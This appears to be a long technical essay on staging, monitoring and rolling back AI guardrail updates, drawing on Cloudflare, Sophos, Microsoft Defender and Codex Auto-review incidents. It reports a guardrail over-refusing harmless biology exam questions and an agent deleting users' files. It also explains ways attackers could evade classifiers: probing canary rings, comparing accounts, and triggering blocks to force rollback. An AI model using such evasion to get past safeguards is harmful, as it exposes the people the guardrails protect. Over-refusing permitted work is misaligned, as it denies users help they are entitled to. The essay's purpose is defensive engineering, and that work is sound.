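Few engineers would wait 75 minutes before looking at the results. But if they apply the same test every few minutes and halt at the first bad result, each look adds to the risk of a false alarm. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, found that continuous checking could more than double the false alarm rate within 10,000 observations. With unlimited data, a false alarm is eventually certain. A simulation in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) applied an ordinary test after every ten survey respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, and also found far more false positives than the intended 5%.

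Sequential tests solve this problem by allowing for any number of looks. A simple one for the invented service keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each block multiplies the score by 3, because a block is three times as likely at a rate of 0.30% as at 0.10%. Each conversation without a block multiplies it by about 0.998, because such a conversation is slightly less likely at the higher rate. The release halts if the score reaches 100.

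If the change is harmless, each conversation leaves the score unchanged on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. The risk of a false alarm therefore stays at or below 1%, even if software recalculates the score after every conversation for a week.

In practice, the release halts if the canary has five blocks in about its first 440 conversations, six in its first 990, and so on, with the threshold rising by one block for roughly every 550 conversations. A fault that blocks an extra 5% of conversations would normally halt the release within about a minute and a half. A fault that tripled the block rate would take a little under an hour on average, though sometimes much longer. Johari and colleagues use a more general version, which averages such scores over many possible effect sizes, because engineers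 don't know in advance how bad a fault will be.

Netflix developed sequential tests for its canaries after its developers kept rerunning tests that were valid only if run once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two real faults that the new method caught. It took 11 seconds to detect one that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and 65 seconds to detect one that made videos slower to start. The old method would have needed at least 30 minutes. Netflix has a lot of traffic, though, and rarer events take longer to detect. Lindon and colleagues warn that data from a little-used type of device may arrive so slowly that viewing habits change during the test.

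Engineers can account for changing traffic by comparing the canary's share of blocks with its share of traffic. If the canary gets 1% of the traffic and the change is harmless, it should produce about 1% of the blocks at any time of day. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential test that compares counts in this way.

All these methods can fail if a few people account for most of the blocks. One novelist who retries a blocked question five times would add five to the count and could halt a good release. Counting each user at most once avoids this, as long as the engineers calculate the normal rate the same way.

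### Choosing who goes first

A canary shows only how an update affects people like those in it. Employees are a convenient first ring because they can report problems directly, but an AI company's staff probably write a lot of code and seldom ask about a sick child. Early-access volunteers are likely to be unusual too. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that Microsoft wants vendors to use rings partly to guard against "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. A guardrail developer might make similar assumptions about languages, apps and the clouds that host the service.

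A random 1% of accounts is a better main canary. Engineers should assign whole accounts rather than individual conversations, because otherwise an attacker blocked by the new guardrail could start another conversation and would almost certainly get the old guardrail. Drawing a new random sample for each release also keeps the same people from being affected by every mistake.

Random selection doesn't work for every customer. A company that sends 2% of the service's traffic through one account can't fit into a 1% ring, so engineers would have to route only part of its traffic to the new guardrail. Other customers shouldn't go first. Microsoft suggests putting less valuable machines in earlier rings and more valuable ones later, and by the same reasoning a developer might update a poison-control line last. But then the earlier rings would include no one like the customer for whom a wrongful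 block would do the most damage. Running the new classifier in shadow mode on that customer's traffic would test it on those requests without putting callers at risk.

Even a random sample covers only the hours when the canary runs. A 75-minute canary might include office workers in Europe but few students in California. Traffic also varies during the day, so 4,170 conversations an hour is only an average. Engineers should therefore base the length of each stage on the number of conversations as well as on elapsed time.

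### Attackers in and out of the ring

A canary on a random 1% of accounts can show that a new guardrail isn't blocking too much, but it can hardly show that the fix works. Of the 1,000 daily attempts to use the jailbreak, only about ten come from those accounts, so a 75-minute stage will more likely than not include none. Collecting 30 attempts would take about three days, and even if the guardrail stopped all 30, it might still miss up to 10% of such attempts.

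Engineers can get better evidence by replaying saved attacks through test accounts in the ring. If the live system stops all 300 of a sufficiently varied set of attempts, it probably misses fewer than 1% of attempts like them. The replays also confirm that the update was released correctly. Cloudflare constantly runs hundreds of tests of its firewall from outside its network, and one of these raised the first alarm in the 2019 outage. Both failed replays and excessive blocks should halt the release automatically.

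A fall in real attempts within the ring is weak evidence of success, because attackers may have moved to accounts outside it. Software vendors have a similar problem. CISA, FBI and ACSC warn that attackers study new patches to find the flaws being fixed, then attack customers who have not yet installed the patches. With a guardrail, the attacker may need only two accounts. If the same prompt fails on one and works on the other, the attacker knows a fix is coming and which account to use until then.

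Attackers can also use an account inside the ring to probe the new guardrail. If the ring is 1% of accounts chosen at random, an attacker with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of having at least one in it. Keeping the ring secret therefore won't help for long, although there is no reason to advertise it. Shorter stages give attackers less time to exploit the difference between rings.

Along with the random 1%, developers can also include accounts known to have used the jailbreak in the first ring. This immediately stops some of the worst misuse and gives engineers more real attempts to study. Developers should leave these accounts out when they calculate wrongful blocks, because the owners are not typical users. Determined attackers will open new accounts, but that will take them some time.

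### A schedule for an emergency

With shadow mode and automatic halts, the invented service could release an urgent change in about half an hour. The schedule below starts once the change has passed its tests and assumes shadow mode runs on separate machines.

| Minutes | Who gets the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Nobody; shadow mode on 10% of traffic | About 6,900 conversations, 35 of them on security, which is enough to catch either fault in the earlier table |
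| 10–20 | 1% of accounts, plus known users of the jailbreak | Gross faults, crashes and broken refusals in about 700 live conversations; replayed attacks against the live system |
| 20–35 | 10% of accounts | Performance under a heavier load, and problems with less common apps and languages in about 10,400 conversations |
| From 35 | Everyone | Rare mistakes and delayed effects |

About 23 attempts succeed during these 35 minutes, compared with about 100 during the slower three-hour release. Most of the reduction comes from shadow mode, which examines ten times as much traffic as the canary would and finds subtle faults before they affect anyone. The live canary only has to catch faults that shadow mode can't. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* divides the work similarly for ordinary software, using a small first ring to catch severe failures and larger rings to measure finer differences.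 But Spotify usually gives the first ring a few hours to a day, which is too long for an emergency.

If the jailbreak is too dangerous for even half an hour's delay, engineers can put the change on 1% of accounts for two minutes before giving it to everyone. The canary would have about 140 conversations in that time. A rule to halt the release at two blocked conversations would have a more than 99% chance of catching a fault that blocks an extra 5% of conversations, and about a 0.9% chance of a false alarm. The delay would let only one or two more jailbreak attempts succeed. The canary would probably have no security conversations in those two minutes, so engineers would learn almost nothing about a fault in security work and would have to keep watching that topic closely after the full release.

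## Rolling back, and what happens when the guardrail breaks

Some faults appear only after everyone has the change. Engineers can then roll back the whole change or turn off the faulty part with a kill switch. Cloudflare used a kill switch to end a global outage in 2019, and it worked within two minutes. The company had two more global outages in late 2025, and both were harder to end. Engineers spent more than two hours finding out what to roll back in November, and a kill switch itself caused the December outage.

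### A bad file for a bot classifier

Cloudflare's Bot Management service is much like a safety classifier. A machine-learning model scores every request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person, and customers use the scores to decide which requests to block. The model relies on a "feature file" that lists the traits to consider. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network at once to keep up with new bots.

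Cloudflare (2025) traces the first outage to 11:05 UTC on November 18, when engineers changed the permissions on that database. The query began to list features more than once, and the file more than doubled in size. The software that read the file normally used about 60 features and had room for 200, but the bad file exceeded that limit.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that routes their traffic. The new proxy crashed when it read the file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore blocked many real people.

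Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing, which looked more like an attack than an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by moving two services to the older proxy. They were not confident that the file had caused the errors until 13:37. At 14:24, they stopped producing new files and confirmed that an old one worked, and by 14:30 they had sent it to the whole network. The last services recovered at 17:06.

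Sending out the old file took about six minutes of a three-hour outage. Engineers spent most of the rest finding the cause, which was in a database that few people would have thought of as part of the bot classifier. A guardrail also depends on things outside the classifier, such as the software that prepares its input. Engineers can find a fault like this sooner if they keep one dated list of changes to all these parts.

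Cloudflare also had to stop the query before restoring the old file, or a new bad file could have replaced it within minutes. A developer that retrains its classifier automatically would have to pause retraining before restoring the old version, or the next round could bring the fault back.

### The kill switch of December 5

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Its firewall needed to examine more of each request, so engineers raised the amount it could hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They released this urgent change gradually.

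During the release, Cloudflare noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers, so they turned it off using a configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds. Cloudflare had been reviewing that system since the November outage.

The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which tells the firewall to run another set of rules. Cloudflare (2025) says its engineers had used the kill switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but had never applied it to a rule of this type. The firewall correctly skipped the rule, but a later step failed when it tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist. The bug had been in the code for years.

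The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The incident lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. These customers were still on the old proxy and used a standard set of Cloudflare's firewall rules. The new proxy did not have the bug.

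The old proxy was the safer one in November, but an older version is not always safe to return to. Each version has its own faults, so engineers need to test the one they plan to fall back on.

The urgent change went out slowly, but the minor change that turned off the test tool went everywhere at once, even though it could have waited. Even three minutes on a canary would probably have exposed the fault. A kill switch needs an instant route for real emergencies, but that doesn't justify using the same route for routine cleanup.

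### What Cloudflare repaired

After the November outage, Cloudflare planned changes that it believed would have reduced the damage in December, but it had not finished them by then. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on May 1, announced that the work was complete.

A new system called Snapstone releases most configuration changes in stages. It monitors the network during each release and automatically reverses a change that causes trouble. Teams can use it for data files like the one that failed in November and switches like the one that failed in December. Staged releases can still be frequent. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 of them for the system that runs customers' own code.

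Cloudflare also changed its software so that when it can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good version, an approach the company calls "fail stale". If there is no good version, the software either lets traffic through or stops it, depending on which the engineers judged better for that product. For Bot Management, they chose to let traffic through.

The November outage had also shown that Cloudflare's repair tools were vulnerable. Customers without an open session could not log in to the control panel, because the login page used a Cloudflare check that was also down. Cloudflare's staff rely on the company's security products too, and only a handful could bypass them in an emergency. The company created backup access to 18 key services and practiced using it on April 7, 2026, in a drill with more than 200 staff.

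Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. The claim is plausible because both faults produced obvious errors within minutes. Staged releases are less likely to catch a fault that affects only a few customers.

### An update that blocked its own repair

The antivirus company Sophos had a harder version of the access problem. On September 19, 2012, it released a detection update that flagged other programs' automatic updaters, as well as its own, as malware. The Register's *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware* (2012) reports that Sophos issued a correction the same evening. But on many machines, the antivirus software had quarantined the program needed to download it.

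Home users could turn off scanning, download the correction, turn scanning back on and clear the quarantine. Companies could centrally turn off scanning or set the product to ignore the updater's folder. But one reader told The Register that technicians still had to visit every affected machine to clear the quarantine.

The damage was worse for customers who had set the product to delete suspicious files. A technician at a medical facility told the SANS Internet Storm Center that Sophos had deleted updaters from hundreds of computers, along with a file that the health-records program needed to open. Other damage was easy to miss. The forum thread *Sophos False Positives 9/19/2012* (gregwanderson and Sokly, 2012) reproduces an alert in which Sophos warned that some programs might seem to work but no longer receive updates. Those programs could stay vulnerable long after the false alarms had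 stopped.

Some computers at Toronto Metropolitan University still had not recovered on November 16, 2012, eight weeks after the correction, according to the university's *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue*.

Sophos blamed human error and fixed a side effect in its engine that had contributed to the false positive, according to iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error*. The update had passed every stage of testing, including false-positive tests. Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst Other Factors* adds that the company planned to make its updating process more resilient and its products better at protecting themselves.

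### Two parts that failed together

On August 18, 2026, Microsoft Defender users began reporting that scans were crashing. Quick and full scans stopped with an error, and offline scans froze at about 90%. The most detailed reports, which CyberInsider summarizes, involved two engine versions combined with any of five detection update versions.

Neither the engine nor the detection update failed in every combination. Microsoft lists one of the two engine versions, 1.1.26070.7, in a package with older detection updates and no known issues. Users found that scans worked again once they installed detection update 1.457.236.0. Windows Central's *Is Microsoft Defender crashing on your PC?* reports that going back to an older update also helped. Some people had already reinstalled Windows, but the crashes returned as soon as Defender updated itself.

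SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved* reports that Microsoft confirmed the fix but gives no cause for the fault. Windows Central suggested that the bad updates might have been meant to block ShieldBreak, a newly disclosed vulnerability in Defender. CyberInsider found no evidence for this in users' reports, and the link remains unconfirmed.

If the updates did protect against ShieldBreak, rolling back to an older one would have restored scans but removed that protection. Installing the newer update was safer once it was available. Until then, administrators had to decide whether to roll back without knowing if they would lose protection.

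### Preparing to reverse a classifier change

Microsoft provides separate commands to restore Defender's previous detection updates and its previous engine. This is useful when engineers know which one is at fault, but it also lets them combine versions that nobody has tested together. A guardrail has more parts than Defender that can end up at mismatched versions.

Suppose the invented service's old classifier used a threshold of 0.50, and its replacement, which gives higher scores, uses 0.80. The new classifier is faulty, so an engineer restores the old one but leaves the threshold at 0.80. A disguised harmful request that the old classifier scores at 0.60 now gets through, although the service used to block it. The mistake causes no software errors, and complaints about wrongful blocks fall, so the rollback looks like a success.

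Engineers can prevent this by giving the model, threshold, prompt and policy a single version number and restoring them together. The same version should also cover any pattern rules and the software that prepares the classifier's input. Engineers should record which jailbreaks each version stops and how severe they are, so that whoever rolls it back knows what protection the service will lose.

They should also keep the old version loaded on servers that are ready to take traffic. If a faulty guardrail wrongly blocks an extra 5% of conversations, that adds about 350 wrongful blocks every minute. Redirecting traffic to a loaded classifier might take one minute, while finding the old files, loading them and starting the servers might take 20, which would mean about 6,600 more wrongful blocks. Running enough servers for the old version to handle the whole service is expensive, so a developer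 might keep it at full capacity for a few days after each release and then reduce it.

A developer may need to keep more than one old version. Suppose version 12 introduces a subtle fault, version 13 blocks a new jailbreak, and engineers discover the fault only after releasing version 13. Rolling back to version 12 would leave the fault in place, while rolling back to version 11 would remove it but let the jailbreak work again. It may be better to build version 14 by adding version 13's protection to version 11, if the developer can do so quickly.

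Engineers should rehearse rolling back each kind of component, whether it is a pattern rule, a threshold, a policy or a whole classifier. Cloudflare's December outage shows that a written procedure and a few past successes are not enough. The rehearsal should use live traffic from a small ring, because a test system may not have the same old bugs. It should also continue until service is back to normal. When Cloudflare restored its bot classifier in November, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel for most of another hour.

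A kill switch for a guardrail also needs a defined fallback. Turning off one pattern rule leaves the classifier running, but turning off the classifier may leave nothing in its place.

The repair channel must not depend on the guardrail. McAfee and CrowdStrike had left machines unable to fetch a fix, and Sophos quarantined its own updater. A hosted guardrail can't quarantine anything, but it can still obstruct repairs. Engineers at an AI company probably use the company's own models to read logs and write code. If a faulty classifier blocks any conversation that mentions the jailbreak, it will also block engineers from using those models to repair it. Engineers need tightly controlled access to a model that doesn't use the guardrail, and a way to restore the guardrail's old version without any model.

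### Who may order a rollback

A rollback will be slow if the engineer on duty has to wake a senior manager first. For most changes, the engineer should be able to restore the last good version without approval and explain afterward. Turning the guardrail off completely should require a second person's approval, since it removes protection against every known attack.

The decision to roll back is harder to assign for changes against the most severe jailbreaks. The engineer may see thousands of wrongful blocks but not know what the change was for, because the developer has kept the details of the jailbreak confidential. Someone who knows should be on call until the release is complete. The developer can also decide beforehand how many wrongful blocks it will accept from such a change.

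Automatic rollback of a guardrail has a weakness that Cloudflare's probably doesn't. An attacker who wants the old guardrail back could send harmless requests worded to trigger the new one, hoping the extra blocks will make the software reverse the change. Assigning accounts to rings at random makes this difficult if the software counts each account only once, because the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to get ten into a 1% ring. For a severe jailbreak, though, it is safer if an alarm stops the release from going further and a person decides whether to reverse it.

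Customers make emergency changes too. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies that had worked around Cloudflare during the November outage, including who approved their routing changes and whether they had a plan to undo them. A company whose AI service blocks its work may likewise switch to another model with weaker guardrails and never switch back.

### Reopening the hole

If a security update breaks something, removing it usually brings back the vulnerability it fixed. In August 2026, an update to Microsoft's .NET Framework, which many Windows programs use, caused problems for some applications. Microsoft offered a setting that avoided the problems by turning off some of the new protections. It warned that the setting might increase exposure to the vulnerabilities and recommended using it only temporarily. Microsoft released a proper fix in September.

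Reversing a guardrail change also lets the jailbreak work again, and by then more people may know about it. Attackers who kept trying will notice, and may guess that they have only a short time to use it.

Engineers have alternatives to a full rollback. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new classifier stops the jailbreak but wrongly blocks 20% of security conversations instead of the usual 1%. Security makes up 0.5% of the service's traffic, and engineers need ten hours to correct the fault. Suppose also that 60% of jailbreak attempts look like security work, and that customers with verified security teams account for 70% of the harmless security conversations but only 2% of the attempts. The pattern rule described earlier matches 70% of attempts and 0.001% of harmless conversations. The table compares five things engineers could do while they correct the fault.

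| Response | Attempts that succeed | Extra wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new classifier | 0 | 4,000 |
| Restore the old one for everyone | 417 | 0 |
| Restore it for security conversations | 250 | 0 |
| Restore it for verified security customers | 8 | 1,200 |
| Restore it for everyone and add the pattern rule | 125 | 40 |

Restoring the old classifier for only one subject can lose its apparent advantage over a full rollback, because attackers choose how to word their requests. Once they notice the difference, they can make every request look like security work, and the number of successful attempts could rise to 417. Choosing the segment by who is asking is safer because it is much harder to pose as a verified customer, although attackers may still steal a customer's account.

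Restoring the old classifier for verified customers avoids about 2,800 wrongful blocks and allows eight attempts, or one for every 330 blocks avoided. Restoring it for everyone with the pattern rule avoids about 1,150 more blocks but allows 117 more attempts, or one for every ten blocks avoided. Of the responses in the table, the rollback for verified customers is therefore best if a successful attempt does as much harm as 10 to 330 wrongful blocks. Engineers should keep the new classifier if an attempt does more harm than that, and restore the old one for everyone, almost certainly with the pattern rule, if it does less.

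The pattern rule has to be ready for this to work. Engineers who used it as a stopgap may have deleted it when the new classifier arrived. It is better to keep the rule, turned off, and test it together with the old classifier as a single version. If the new classifier fails, they can go back to that version instead of the old classifier alone, which let every attempt through. Before switching, they should replay recent attempts against the rule, because attackers may have learned to avoid it.

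### When the guardrail stops working

A guardrail can also break when there is no change to roll back. Its servers may fail, or a surge of traffic may slow it so much that verdicts arrive too late. It fails open if it then lets traffic through unchecked, and fails closed if it blocks the traffic.

If the software can't read a new policy or classifier file, it's usually best to keep using the last good version and alert the engineers. The service then has the same protection it had before the update, with the same gaps. This doesn't help if the servers are down, because the old version can't run either. It may also be inadequate if the new file was meant to stop a very dangerous jailbreak. In that case, the developer can restrict requests on that subject until the file loads.

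The software must also detect when the guardrail has failed. In November 2025, Cloudflare's old proxy gave every request a score of zero, and customers noticed because they were blocking real visitors. In most safety classifiers, a low score means a request is harmless, so the same fault would let everything through without errors or complaints. Software should therefore never treat a missing score as zero. Developers can also send known attacks through test accounts every few minutes and raise an alarm if one gets through.

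Suppose the invented service loses its guardrail for 25 minutes, as long as Cloudflare's December outage. It would handle about 174,000 conversations, including 17 attempts to use the jailbreak. Failing closed would block all 174,000 conversations, or about 10,000 for each attempt, while failing open would let all 17 attempts reach the main model. This count leaves out every other attack the guardrail normally stops, and attackers who learn of the failure may rush to exploit it, so the real case for failing closed is somewhat stronger.

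The main model's own safety training offers only limited protection. It stopped few of the jailbreak attempts in the automated test by Sharma and colleagues, though it would presumably do better against people who ask for something harmful without using a jailbreak.

If the service has a light check in front of its main classifier, and that check still works, the developer can fail closed on suspicious conversations alone. Suppose the check marks 5% of traffic as suspicious, including 95% of the attempts. Stopping this traffic would block about 8,700 conversations and prevent 16 or 17 successful attempts, or about 530 blocked conversations for each attempt prevented. If one successful attempt in 10,000 led to a disaster as bad as 10 million wrongful blocks, a successful attempt would on average be as bad as 1,000 wrongful blocks. The developer should then stop the suspicious conversations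 but not the whole service.

The developer could instead send the suspicious conversations to a weaker fallback model. Users would get a worse answer, which most would prefer to none, and attackers would get only what the weaker model can provide. This is a good choice if that model adds little to what attackers could find elsewhere. The fallback model needs its own guardrail, on separate servers, or the same failure may disable both guardrails.

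The fallback also needs enough capacity, because if it collapses under the extra traffic, it has in effect failed closed. The invented service's fallback normally receives about 10,000 wrongly blocked conversations a day, plus the harmful ones. Sending it 5% of all traffic would multiply its load by about fifty, and sending it everything would multiply its load by nearly a thousand.

The right choice also depends on how much harm an answer could do.

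| Possible harm | If a new file is unreadable | If the classifier doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as insults or crude jokes | Use the last good version | Fail open and check the conversations later |
| Serious but limited, such as help with fraud | Use the last good version | Send suspicious conversations to the fallback model |
| Catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon | Use the last good version, and restrict the subject if that version has a known gap | Fail closed on suspicious conversations, or on everything if the light check is also down |

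Cloudflare said after the December outage that some of its services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. That is reasonable when customers bear most of the risk. A shop, for example, might accept a few more bots to keep its website running. But if a guardrail protects against weapons, most of the people at risk aren't customers and have no say in the choice, so the developer should offer it only for guardrails against lesser harms.

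A service should treat a single request that the classifier can't process differently from a general failure. If it lets such requests through, attackers will look for inputs that make the classifier fail. Blocking one request affects only one conversation, so the guardrail can nearly always fail closed there, even on a service that would fail open in a general failure.

After a guardrail fails open, engineers can run the repaired version over the conversations that went unchecked, if the service has kept them. They can then find and suspend the accounts that received harmful answers, though they can't take the answers back. At the invented service, ten copies of a classifier that takes one second per conversation would need about five hours to check all 174,000. It makes sense to start with accounts that have attempted the jailbreak before.

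## Noticing that harmless work is being blocked

A guardrail that blocks too much may not set off the alarms that sounded within minutes of Cloudflare's outages. Someone whose question is wrongly blocked will probably reword it, try another service or give up. Few people write to the developer, and those who do may not be able to prove they meant no harm.

Overall figures can hide the problem. OpenAI acknowledges in its developer documentation that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work, but expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. As with the canary's overall block rate, that portion could be small even if one group of users could hardly work at all.

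The figures can also improve without any fix. Suppose the guardrail wrongly blocks 20% of the service's 50,000 daily security conversations, or 10,000. If half the people who do security work then leave, the number of wrongful blocks falls to 5,000, and engineers may think the guardrail is getting better.

### The Codex reviewer

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and runs programs on a user's machine. It normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and it needs permission to do anything outside those limits. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second AI agent gives or refuses this permission in the user's place. The reviewer follows a written policy, so engineers can change its behavior by editing the text.

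*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates auto-review with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user only after the other three.

Wrongful denials are easy to miss. When the reviewer denies an action, it sends its reasons to Codex, which often finds another way to do the job, so the user may notice only that the task took longer. If a bad update doubled the denials to 14 in 10,000 actions, users might get six interruptions instead of three, and few would suspect a fault.

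OpenAI tested the reviewer on a sample of actions that its own staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. Trębacz and colleagues point out that people sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand, so the reviewer may have been right to deny some of these actions. OpenAI's staff may also use Codex differently than its customers do.

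According to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), the stable release of that version of the command-line tool came out on July 9, 2026. Vaughan writes in a blog post, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, that this release included a new prompt for the reviewer, which OpenAI also calls Guardian. Four days later, version 0.144.2 restored the previous policy, request format and tool behavior. The release note that Vaughan quotes attributes the reversal to "a prompting regression" and gives no further explanation.

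Vaughan claims that the new prompt made the reviewer block ordinary work, treating sending code to a private repository as data theft, publishing a software package as an attack on other people's software, and routinely replacing passwords as an attempt to steal them. The first mistake is easy to imagine, because OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists sending private data to untrusted destinations among the actions to block. Programmers often send private code to outside servers, so the reviewer has to work out which servers they trust.

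The reversal is well documented, but Vaughan's account of wrongful blocks is unconfirmed and has little evidence behind it. The post cites the release notes for version 0.144.0 as its source for the blocked code uploads, but OpenAI published those notes before most users had the version. Most of the complaints the post lists are about a different classifier, which screens conversations for cybersecurity risks. A "prompting regression" could also mean that the reviewer approved too much, or that it handled the new request format incorrectly.

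If Vaughan is right, comparing the old and new prompts on recorded actions could probably have caught the fault, because programmers send code to repositories so often that the sample would have included many examples. Vaughan rightly objects that no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt is better in every case, but engineers don't need that guarantee to notice that a prompt blocks one of the most common things programmers do.

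Testing in an early ring may also have failed to catch the fault. Tech Dev Notes lists version 0.144.0 as promoted from the alpha channel, which is for early test versions. If those versions already had the new prompt, their users either didn't run into the problem or didn't report it in time. OpenAI put the fix in a new version of the tool, so users had to install that version to get the old reviewer back.

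### When users turn the guardrail off

Codex users who are tired of interruptions can switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions, or write rules that approve whole classes of command in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

In a separate post about its code-review agent, OpenAI warns that people will bypass a defense that is slow, noisy or cumbersome. It chose to let that agent miss somewhat more problems in return for fewer false alarms. That tradeoff is easier to accept in code review than in a guardrail against weapons, but people find ways around both kinds of safeguard when they are annoying.

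Working without the safeguards has its own risks. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, most often in Full Access mode, where neither the sandbox nor Auto-review could stop it. Sottiaux does not say why those users had chosen that mode, so false alarms may have played no part. But if false alarms do annoy people into choosing it, they are exposed to the same accident. The reviewer also stops recording denials for them once they switch, which makes its statistics look better.

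Users can't turn off the separate classifier for cybersecurity risks so easily. When it flags a request, OpenAI sends the request to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. After repeated flags, OpenAI may reroute everything the account sends until the user obtains verified access or the restriction ends (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). A programmer repeatedly flagged for security work could then get worse help with a spreadsheet. If engineers counted rerouted requests by topic, they might look for a fault in how the classifier handles spreadsheets, even though the earlier flags on the account caused the rerouting.

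In *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, Vaughan (2026) counted at least ten substantial complaints about false positives between April and July 2026, from people doing work such as system administration and routine code maintenance. Vaughan reported that the problem was still unresolved in late August. The complaints are enough to show which kinds of work to test, but they can't be used to estimate a false positive rate because nobody knows how many other users had the same problem and didn't report it.

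### Measuring Fable 5 from the outside

Outsiders can check for this without waiting for complaints by sending a model harmless questions and counting how many it refuses to answer. The unsigned and undated *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent each one to Fable 5 in a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The instructions were the same every time, and a program counted the blocks.

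The same questions went to Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. If Opus had failed to answer some, the fault might have been in the questions or the test software. Opus answered all 120, while Fable 5's guardrail blocked 43, or 36%.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
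| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how the body senses taste and smell. Claude Code reported each block as an error citing a possible usage policy violation. When several agents work together, one such error can stop the whole job.

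The 36% figure depends on which subjects were tested, so it does not estimate how often Fable 5 blocks ordinary users. Half the subjects had no blocks, and a test with more mathematics and less biology would have given a much lower figure. The results for individual subjects are more useful, although 15 questions is a small sample. None of the 15 computer security questions were blocked, but the true rate for such questions could plausibly be as high as 18%. The test also used exam questions, so it shows little about how often the guardrail interrupts actual programming.

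Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but that difference, though emphasized in the measurement, could be luck. Only four of the 30 questions in the two subjects got through, all of them in virology. If both subjects had the same block rate, all four would fall in the same subject about one time in ten. But chance can't explain why the guardrail blocked both subjects so heavily.

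The biology blocks look more like the safety margin Anthropic chose when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked than a misfire, as they are classified in the measurement. This matters because engineers would fix a misfire by looking for a bug, whereas someone has to decide whether a deliberate block is still worth having.

The measurement comes with a warning that it is a snapshot, because Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. Anthropic replaced its biology classifier in August 2026, so the biology figures may already be out of date. The method is still useful because a developer could run a fixed set of harmless questions every day, with an unguarded or less strict model as the control, and notice a sudden rise in blocks before any user complained.

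### Why most blocks are mistakes

Even an accurate guardrail blocks far more harmless conversations than attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose the invented service introduces a classifier that stops 990 of the 1,000 daily jailbreak attempts but raises the false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.30%. It now wrongly blocks about 30,000 conversations a day instead of 10,000, or roughly 20 more for each attempt stopped.

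The service makes 30,990 blocks a day in total, and only 990 of them, or about 3%, are correct. In general, if *π* is the share of conversations that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks the guardrail catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

Here *π* is 0.0001, *r* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.003, so 3.2% of blocks are correct. Catching every attack would hardly change that share. Cutting the false positive rate back to 0.10% would raise it to 9%. For half of all blocks to be correct, the guardrail could wrongly block only about one harmless conversation in 10,000.

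This calculation counts only the new jailbreak. If the guardrail also stops 5,000 other harmful requests a day, about 17% of its blocks are correct, so a block is still weak evidence that a user is dangerous. If the service suspended every account after one block for the new jailbreak, it would suspend about 30 harmless users for each attacker, assuming one conversation per user.

Waiting for a second block helps less than it seems to, because mistakes aren't spread randomly across users. A harmless user whose normal work triggers the classifier 20% of the time would have two conversations both blocked once in 25 times, compared with about once in 110,000 if mistakes were random. Rules based on repeated flags therefore most affect people who do the same sensitive but legitimate work every day.

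### When twenty wrongful blocks are worth it

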